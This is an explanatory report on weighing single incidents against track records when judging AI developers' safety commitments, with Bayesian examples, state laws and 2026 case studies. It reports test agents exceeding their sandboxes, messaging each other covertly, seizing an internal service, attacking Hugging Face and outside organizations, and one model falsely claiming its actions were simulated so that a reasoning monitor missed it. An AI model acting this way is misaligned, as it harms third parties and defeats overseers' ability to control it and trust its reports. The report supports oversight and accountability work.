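# Weighing single incidents against track records when judging AI developers

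## What it means to judge an AI developer's trustworthiness

AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, make public promises about safety. They promise to test a model before they release it, to hold back one that is too dangerous, and to report serious accidents. Customers, regulators, investors and forecasters rely on those promises to some degree, and most of them will eventually see a developer with a decent record have a lapse. The lapse may be a breach, where the developer fails to do something it committed to do, such as run a promised test. It may also be an incident, where a system causes harm or escapes its intended limits, such as a model getting out of the environment in which staff were testing it. In either case, the people who rely on the developer have to weigh one bad event against everything else they know about it to decide what to expect next.

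A dated forecast of what an AI developer will do is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to renew a contract in March than a general judgment of whether the company is trustworthy. Two people can disagree about the general judgment for years without either being wrong about a fact, but they can check a forecast once its date arrives. Trustworthiness then becomes the probability that the developer will do a stated thing that it ought to do. Three forecasts cover much of what outsiders need to know.

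- Will the developer follow its own safety framework at its next major release?
- Will it disclose a serious incident within a set time?
- Will it keep a commitment that has become expensive?

The same company can warrant quite different probabilities on the three. An assessor has to know what developers have promised, and to whom, before estimating any of these probabilities.

### The promises

A safety framework, also called a scaling policy, is a developer's published set of rules tying what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. Many of the rules are conditional. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will put certain protections in place before release or will not release the model. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, Google its Frontier Safety Framework and xAI its Risk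 Management Framework. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites a count of 12 developers that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Gallagher's organization, the Midas Project, is a nonprofit watchdog that is sharply critical of the developers. The main complaint is that the company that wants to release the model also writes the rules and judges whether it has met them.

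Frameworks grew up alongside promises to governments. In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The signatories undertook to:

- attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, and have outsiders do the same ("red-teaming")
- share information about risks with governments and each other
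- protect their model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated content
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer detection

Nobody set up a way to monitor the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found much of the wording too vague to determine whether a company had complied. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, but this measures disclosure more than conduct, since a company that protected its model weights well without publishing how would have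 scored zero for it. The commitments remained in place after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the signatories had only promised to keep them until regulation covered the same issues.

According to Gallagher, the major US developers promised world leaders at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks, with risk thresholds that would trigger specific safeguards. The promise was still voluntary and carried no penalty, but outsiders now had each company's public commitment to follow a document that anyone could read.

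### Which promises are now law

California was the first state to make that promise legally enforceable. Its Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million and it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lets a developer change its framework but requires it to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are complying. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation.

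New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Unlike California's law, it makes the maximum fine depend on a developer's track record. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that California's maximum is the same for a fifth violation as for a first, while New York's rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for each later one. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* confirms that a developer violates the New York law if it fails to follow its own framework.

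In mid-November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. The unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Registration for large developers is already open, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law may still change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the original bill, has asked for tougher rules.

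The European equivalent is the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which was created under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign take on duties similar to the American ones. The Act's original timetable gave the European Commission power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models from August 2026.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's approach. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the power to check. But the legal duty can be no stronger than what the developer chose to write, so a company with an undemanding framework can easily comply. Some developers also keep two documents, a detailed voluntary one and a separate one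 for regulators, so anyone who asks whether a company "followed its framework" has to specify which one.

### Wording the forecasts so that someone can settle them

For the first forecast, suppose the question is, "When developer X next releases a model with a new version number, will it publish, by the day of release, every assessment that its legally required framework promises?" Anyone can check this online. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, commits the company to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, so a reader can look for four tiers in the documents that accompany a release. The Midas Project did this and alleges that the tiers are missing from three releases. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that it is "confident" it complies. The question specifies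 a new version number because developers update existing models all the time, and SB 53 leaves each developer to describe how it decides that an update is substantial enough to need new disclosures. A forecaster who asks about a "major release" without defining it therefore lets the developer decide what counts. Even when the question is well worded, the answer can show that the company published an assessment but gives little evidence of how well anyone carried it out.

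State law offers a possible test for the second forecast, on disclosure, but outsiders will usually be unable to tell whether a given developer passed it. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York will give them 72 hours. Both cut the time to 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statutory definition is narrow. An event generally qualifies only if somebody is hurt or killed, if a catastrophic risk comes about (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), or if a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models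 broke out of a test environment. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027.

It is better to ask about public disclosure, with a plainer threshold: "If one of the developer's models gains access to an outside company's systems without permission, will the developer say so publicly within 30 days of finding out?" The question also needs to define when the clock starts. California counts from discovery, while the text on the New York State Senate site counts from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. That second trigger makes it harder to delay disclosure by putting off the official finding. However carefully the question is worded, a developer that successfully hides an incident looks the same as one that had none, so any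 record of prompt disclosure will make companies that are good at hiding incidents look better than they are.

The third forecast is about costly tests, meaning occasions when keeping a commitment goes against the developer's commercial interest. Most promises are easy to keep most of the time. A promise to delay a dangerous model doesn't constrain a company until it has such a model and a competitor is about to release one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, says in remarks quoted by Gallagher that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. This forecast needs three possible outcomes, while the other two need only a yes or a no. The developer may keep the commitment, break it, or rewrite it before it takes effect. Anthropic rewrote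 its commitment in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. That was a revision rather than a breach, and SB 53 allows revisions. Somebody who had planned around the old promise may not care much about the distinction, so whoever writes the forecast question should specify in advance how a revision will count.

### Competence, honesty and willingness to bear costs

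The three forecasts draw on different traits. Competence is the ability to do what one intends: to build a secure test environment, for example, or to notice within hours that it has failed. Honesty is telling outsiders the truth, even when it is embarrassing. Willingness to make sacrifices leads a company to delay a launch when its rules require it. A developer can have any of these traits without the others. A brilliant engineering company could conceal its failures, for example, and a company that reports its failures openly could keep having them.

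A lapse may therefore count against a developer on one trait without affecting how we judge the others. Suppose a technician misconfigures a firewall and a model gets onto the internet, and the company publishes a full account within the week. Its customers should lower their estimate of its competence, but not of its honesty, since the full account is evidence in its favor. SB 53 makes a similar distinction. Its ban on misleading statements exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest and reasonable mistake about compliance does not violate it.

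In practice the traits are hard to tell apart, and Karnofsky's remark suggests one reason. Suppose that admitting to a dangerous capability would force a company to stop. Its unwillingness to stop may then lead it to read test results too optimistically, which outsiders could mistake for poor measurement or dishonesty. An assessor who cannot tell which trait failed should count the failure partly against each of them, and say so.

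### A little arithmetic

To say how far a lapse should move a forecast takes four terms and some counting. The numbers that follow are invented.

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 80 are careful and 20 are careless. Careful developers have a lapse at one major release in ten, and careless ones at one in two. Before any new evidence is counted, the probability that a given developer is careless is 20 in 100, or odds of 20 to 80 (1 to 4). This probability is called the prior.

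Now each of the 100 developers makes one release. Eight of the careful developers have a lapse, and so do ten of the careless ones, so ten of the 18 developers with a lapse are careless. The odds that a developer is careless were 1 to 4 before its lapse and are 10 to 8, or 5 to 4, after it. They rose fivefold because a careless developer is five times as likely as a careful one to have a lapse. This factor of five is the likelihood ratio. In general, the new odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

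The lapse changes the forecast for the next release less than it changes the judgment of the developer's character. The chance that the developer is careless has risen from 20% to about 56%. But if the 18 developers that lapsed each make another release, about six will lapse again, so the chance of a lapse has risen from 18% to about a third. A customer who cares only about the next release has more reason to worry than before, but should still expect no lapse.

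Exposure is the number of occasions on which a lapse could have occurred. In the example it was one. Suppose instead that every developer has made ten releases, with the same lapse rates throughout and no release affecting another, and that the developer in question has had exactly one lapse. About 31 of the 80 careful developers would have that record, but probably none of the 20 careless ones, since they average five lapses in ten releases. The nine releases without a lapse therefore make it almost certain that this developer is careful. The chance of a lapse at its next release is about one in ten, which is lower than the 18 in 100 that an observer would have given a developer with no known record.

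The same calculation applies to kept promises. If careless developers publish an annual update to their framework as reliably as careful ones do, because publishing it takes little effort, then the likelihood ratio is 1 and an observer can't use the update to distinguish between them. Even a long list of kept commitments can be very weak evidence of trustworthiness if every one was easy to keep.

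People who argue about a developer's latest lapse tend to start from one of two intuitions. The first is that one lapse can reveal character, because there are things a trustworthy company would almost never do. In the terms above, this means the likelihood ratio is very large. The second is that one event is a small sample, and any company with enough chances to fail will eventually fail at something, which is a reason to ask about exposure.

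## Finding out whether a lapse is one event or several

Before comparing a developer's lapses with its exposure, an assessor has to decide what counts as one lapse. In July and August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each announced that models under test had got into other organizations' computer systems. That is three lapses if the assessor counts announcements, but several hundred if they count the individual test runs involved. The forecast determines both the right unit and whether the lapses form a pattern, meaning that they share a cause and come more often than chance would produce at an ordinary rate.

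The assessor needs to find out:

1. when the event began, when it did harm and when people learned of it
2. whether there were earlier warnings, and who saw them
3. how many times the same thing could have happened
4. whether other developers had the same failure
5. who detected it

All three companies' incidents happened in tests of how well a model can hack. The tester gives the model a target on a closed network and tells it to break in. The safeguards that ship with public models are off so that the test can measure what the model can do, so safety depends heavily on the network really being closed.

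### The calendar of the OpenAI incident

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had reached the internet during a test and intruded on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The announcement described a single incident. In the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, the calendar starts in May. (An agent, in what follows, is a model working through a task on its own.)

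| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
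| July 7 | Testing resumes with new restrictions. Agents are back on the internet the next day. |
| July 11–13 | Agents intrude on Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| July 19–20 | A new alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role. |

For a forecast of how often OpenAI loses control of a model, the May, June and July incidents are probably one lapse rather than three independent failures, because they share a cause. OpenAI trained the agents that drove the July intrusion during the weeks when the earlier messages and internet access were occurring. Those agents then returned to the same internal service and started leaving messages again.

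A forecast of whether OpenAI acts on warnings needs a different count. Late May, June 27 and July 5 were separate occasions on which somebody at the company had a reason to stop and look. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having missed or failed to act on several of them, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The three are not equally bad, though. On July 5 the staff did act. They closed the routes they knew about and told the supplier of the software the next day, and the agents later got out through a flaw that nobody had known of. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response were unaware of the agents' message exchange and its significance, although another team had seen signs of it in late May. That is a failure to pass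 information on, which is a different weakness from ignoring it. (Whether OpenAI's own framework required a halt is a further question, for the record of its commitments.)

Precursors, or earlier events with the same cause, are much easier to pick out once you know the outcome. To judge the June 27 decision fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff look into and rightly dismiss. Dismissing one more was ordinary if they dismiss hundreds a month, but a serious mistake if they see three a year.

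The early part of the timeline also relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, the nonprofit evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research, but it limited their investigation to June 26 through July 13. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the scope did not include the earlier incidents in training or confirming OpenAI's own report. There is some reason to believe OpenAI about the late-May sighting, because it is embarrassing to admit.

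### Anthropic's three incidents, and a fourth

Anthropic began searching its own test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and published the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In 141,006 runs (a run is one attempt by a model at a test task), it found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Four of the six affected the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest in April.

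The tests ran in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies. An open connection is easy to confuse with an escape. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction noting that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape".

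On September 9 Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. The addition brought the total to seven runs and moved the start of the problem back by about three months. Notes written in August that dated the earliest incident to April were therefore wrong, although they matched the developer's best information at the time.

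The four incidents look like a single half-year lapse in sealing test environments, since the same partner built every environment and each had the same kind of fault. But the models' behavior once they were on the internet was a second failure. In July Anthropic thought that the models had mostly mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that they tended to read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and that they would risk real harm to finish a narrow task. It had described milder forms of both behaviors in documents published with earlier models, so this failure had public precursors too, although Anthropic says that its checks before release did not lead it to expect anything this severe.

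### Working out a rate

Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2.1 per 100,000. That rate is imprecise because it rests on so few incidents. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, finding three is consistent with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 in that many runs, which is a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000.

Even that wide interval is probably too narrow, because the incidents all came from one partner's environments and so were not independent. A rate for those environments alone would be more useful, and it would be higher if any of the 141,006 runs took place elsewhere. The January incident can't simply be added to the other three, because it came from transcripts outside those 141,006 runs.

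The choice of exposure can greatly change the estimated rate. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case as severe. Four incidents in 481 million is less than one per 100 million, more than 2,000 times lower than the first rate, although the company's conduct is the same in both calculations. Most of those transcripts add little relevant exposure, because a first scan found signs of possible internet access in only 9.2 million of them.

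The closest published figure for OpenAI's exposure comes from METR, which reports that the July tests launched "tens of thousands of agents". About 1,200 of them joined the message exchange, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Counting this as one incident gives a rate of between one and ten per 100,000 agents, which looks close to Anthropic's figure. Counting each agent that attacked gives between 700 and 7,000 per 100,000.

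Neither figure is comparable with Anthropic's. The 700 agents recruited one another, so they were far from 700 separate failures. The denominator covers a few days of one very hard test, which investigators examined because something had gone wrong, while Anthropic's covers a broad review of past tests. The events were also of different kinds, because OpenAI's models overcame the controls meant to hold them, while Anthropic's found a connection already open. OpenAI mentioned in July that models had also used exposed credentials to get into a few outside accounts during other tests, and the 700 doesn't include those cases.

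A fair comparison would have one tester run several developers' models in the same setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, came close to this by accident. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in a routine hacking test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The test covered seven models in 122 runs between July 25 and 28, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the 19 actions occurred in 10 of the runs, with 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 8% of runs therefore included an unsanctioned action, a far higher rate than Anthropic's, but AISI had given the models internet access on purpose. A proper comparison of the two models would also need to divide each model's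 total by its number of runs.

### When several developers have the same failure

Meta announced its incident on August 5, and CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* called it the third such case in recent weeks. Three companies had reported cases, but there were only two causes, because the same error by one supplier, Irregular, was behind Meta's incident and all four of Anthropic's. According to CTV News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its model internet access, and that the model had then exploited a weakness in an outside service. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same" problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Model’s Hack Mirrors Previous OpenAI and Anthropic Security Breaches*.

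A lapse is evidence about a particular developer only to the extent that a better developer would have avoided it. In the invented example of the 100 developers, the likelihood ratio was five. Suppose instead that a widely used tester leaves its network open, and that half of careful developers and nine in ten careless ones fail to notice. The ratio is then only 1.8, so the chance that a developer that failed to notice is careless rises from 20% to about 31%. With a ratio of five, it would rise to about 56%.

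The shared failure changes the estimate for every other developer. If two of the richest companies in the field both relied on a contractor's network without checking that it was closed, then checking was probably not normal practice. A developer that has reported nothing may have had better controls or better luck, or may not have looked, so it is worth asking which. METR (2026), which runs its own tests, reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

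Anthropic and Meta still bear some responsibility, because a developer chooses its contractors and can test their work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense. The open connection also explains only how the models reached real systems, not why they attacked them. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the incidents as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Anthropic models did so about 30% of the time. Mythos 5 also accounted for most of the trouble in the UK test, where Irregular's error played no part. Mythos 5's recklessness is therefore evidence about Anthropic, even though the faulty network was an industry problem.

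### Who noticed

Hugging Face caught the intrusion on its own systems. OpenAI's first announcement states that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is accurate about the activity on OpenAI's network. But Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents had got into Hugging Face until a week after the event. On July 17 it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

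Anthropic found its incidents itself, but only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. Until then, it had mostly reviewed samples of its test transcripts after the fact. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations in its July report, and neither had noticed anything. The fourth incident turned up while staff were assembling transcripts for METR. Meta learned of its case from Irregular, according to *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026).

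The number of known lapses depends on how good people are at finding them. If a developer noticed only one incident in four, for example, one known incident would suggest about four in total. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known, so it caught 75% at best. Its much larger second search found no more of similar severity, which is encouraging, although Claude did the second stage of the reviewing. Anthropic also reports that one of its newer types of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

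Detection also affects when incidents become known, so a cluster of disclosures may only mean that searching has improved, not that the industry has suddenly lost control. Three developers made announcements within 16 days, but Anthropic's incidents went back to January, and they came out together because OpenAI's news prompted people to look.

### What incident databases count

Several organizations collect reports of AI incidents in public databases, but the number of entries for a developer doesn't measure the risk its systems pose. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) explains that a count of incidents mixes the true rate of harm with how widely people use the systems, delays in reporting and media attention. If two developers' products do harm equally often per use, but one has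 ten times the customers and journalists are twice as likely to write up its failures, that developer will have 20 times the entries.

The researchers used self-driving cars as a test case because California requires companies to report incidents involving them, which provides an independent check. They adapted the way health officials track epidemics, dividing the history of a type of incident into six phases. They compared the phases they inferred from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, with those in the mandatory reports. The two sources scored 0.062 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts who read the same data, however, could find turning points that the statistics missed.

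Duplicate entries can also make one event look like several. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) have the same date and apparently describe the same event. One summary attributes the event to the testing partner and mentions "system modifications", while the other refers to a misconfigured model and states that no damage occurred. Both summaries were written by AI. Counting the entries separately would add two incidents to Meta's record, one harmful and one harmless.

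Sorting incidents by severity doesn't solve the problem, because people disagree about severity. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports of ten incidents and rated the harm in each. Their agreement was 0.31 on a similar scale, which is conventionally called "fair". Ten incidents is a small sample, but the reviewers had the same instructions and documents, and most people arguing about a developer share less than that.

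### When nothing bad happens

Databases of harm also tend to leave out near misses, the events that would have done harm but for good luck. People judge these badly. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to rate a fictional spacecraft manager who, under time pressure, had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three versions, in which the manager made the same decisions but the outcome differed. In one the mission went well, in another it failed, and in the third the flaw caused a fault that the craft survived only because of how it happened to be lined up with the sun. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and lower after the failure. In a further experiment, people who knew about earlier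 near misses were more willing to take a risk.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed the underlying habit, outcome bias, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students thought worse of the decision when the patient died than when the patient lived, although they knew that the doctor had the same information either way. Those the researchers asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect such judgments, but the outcomes still affected theirs.

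The June 27 decision to let the test continue would have been just as good or bad if OpenAI's agents had never reached Hugging Face, though few people outside the company would have heard of it. Knowing the outcome also biases judgment against the developer. The intrusion makes the July 7 restart look reckless, but the staff who approved it had just closed every route they knew about. One remedy is to write down what the staff knew on the day and judge the decision on that alone.

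Near misses therefore belong in the count whenever the forecast is about how carefully a developer works. In August, Anthropic reported that while checking its own test environments it had found several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to outside harm. METR also reported near misses of its own. Attackers had stolen a key that gave them access to public models, and others had tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believed that it had lost nothing sensitive, but it still increased its spending on security. A near miss should count much like an incident if only chance prevented the harm, but it is partly good news about the developer if a second safeguard stopped the model.

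With AI models, investigators can sometimes measure how much an outcome depended on luck by rerunning the model from the middle of the event. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped its attack. Anthropic cited this in July as a reason for "cautious optimism". When it later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the attack continued in most of the reruns. After those results in September, anyone who had given the model credit for stopping should have withdrawn most of it.

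## Compiling a record of kept and broken safety commitments

Safety commitments need a record separate from the list of incidents, because a developer can break a commitment without hurting anybody, and its models can do harm even when it has kept all its commitments. A ledger works well for this, with one row for each occasion on which the developer could have kept or broken a particular commitment.

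An assessor begins with the developer's published policies and copies out every commitment that an outsider could, at least in principle, catch the company breaking. "We will publish our test results on the day of release" goes in. "We take safety seriously" stays out, because no single event would contradict it. Then come the dates. A promise tied to releases gets a row for each release. A promise that applies all the time, such as limiting which employees can reach the model weights, has no natural occasions, so the assessor might give it one row a year. Each row gets one of five marks:

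- kept, if there is evidence that the developer did what it promised
- breached, if there is evidence that it did not, and the developer offers no other reading
- disputed, if the developer contests the facts or the meaning of the promise
- revised, if the developer changed or withdrew the promise before it applied
- unknown, if outsiders cannot tell

It helps to save a copy of the policy in force at the time, since companies replace old versions, and to note who found the problem and how the developer responded.

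A developer that makes more promises has more chances to break one. If one developer makes 40 promises and breaks four, while another makes five and breaks one, the first has four times as many breaches but half the breach rate. Breach rates don't help in judging a third developer that makes no promises and so has none to break. Comparisons are safest on promises that several developers share, and an assessor should keep a separate list of what each one has declined to promise.

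Commitments are harder to score when the company has published nothing about them. A company that doesn't describe how it protects its model weights may have neglected them, or it may have protected them well and withheld the details so as not to help thieves. A blanket rule would therefore either penalize discretion, by marking every such commitment as breached, or reward neglect, by marking them all as kept.

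### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues had to make this choice 480 times, once for each of 30 indicators at each of 16 companies. They took the wording of the indicators from the White House text, with two to seven indicators for each commitment. They looked only at what the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored one on an indicator if its publications showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the evidence was weak or missing. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

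OpenAI ranked first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple ranked last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average was 53.3% and the median 50%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed that September.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero but has full marks in the table of scores. Palantir's three entries thus moved an average across 16 companies by about six percentage points, which is a good reason to publish the individual entries along with any total.

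The study scores disclosure more than conduct, so a ledger would list many of its zeros as "unknown" rather than "breached". The researchers acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish anything. Some of the scores of one are also doubtful. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that generate them and got the points automatically. The eight that did averaged 83.9%. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although the researchers observed that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

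The scores are still useful as a measure of how much of its work a company shows. OpenAI's first place is compatible with its having the most disputed rows in 2026, since a company that publishes long safety reports gives its critics more to check.

### When a rule turns out narrower than it looked

In several recent disputes, a developer released a model, critics pointed to a rule that the release seemed to break, and the developer replied that the rule didn't cover that case.

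OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but treated it as High risk as a precaution because it could not rule this out. The framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment (a model deceiving its developer or working against it) when the company used a High-risk model internally. In the safety report for the release, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. In a note, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High hacking ability occurred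 "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own rules and therefore violated SB 53. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied. The spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed that judgment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the rule did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should in any case have clarified its rules before the release.

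To its credit, OpenAI raised the problem itself in the document that accompanied the model. Its handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule it out. But it relied on substitutes for a robust test of long-range autonomy, which it said it did not have, and assumed that this ability was absent.

The similar allegations against Google and xAI come from Gallagher, whose organization brought them. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework commits it to run new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini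 3 Pro, and later said Google had run further evaluations that confirmed its safety. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

If Google ran the further evaluations before the launch, it kept a promise to evaluate and failed only to show anyone the results. Outsiders can't tell whether it ran them, so this entry in the record stays disputed.

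xAI's case turns on a number. The framework that it published in August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when the model acts on its own, as coding models often do. The next case that Gallagher mentions, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%, just within the limit.

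A fair test of such replies is whether a careful reader of the policy would have predicted the exemption the day before the release. xAI does worst, unless its framework contained an exception for coding models that Gallagher overlooked. OpenAI does only a little better, since it concedes in its own note that the wording "could give the impression" that the safeguards were mandatory. Google's answer depends on facts that only Google has. But xAI does badly partly because it wrote down a clear limit on lying, and a developer without one could have released the same model without breaking a commitment.

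### Whether a model crossed the "Critical" line

Critical is the Preparedness Framework's top level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

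After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several experts argued that the models had reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, that a plain reading of the rule supported this conclusion, but he thought "all severity levels" might require deeper exploits than the agents had used. That doubt does not affect the other way of reaching Critical, which is carrying out a new attack from a general goal, although people could disagree about how well defended Hugging Face was.

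OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had rated only High. It also said that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the intrusion. The announcement does not name the internal research model that, according to OpenAI's later report, did most to drive the incident, so the July row remains disputed, at least for that model.

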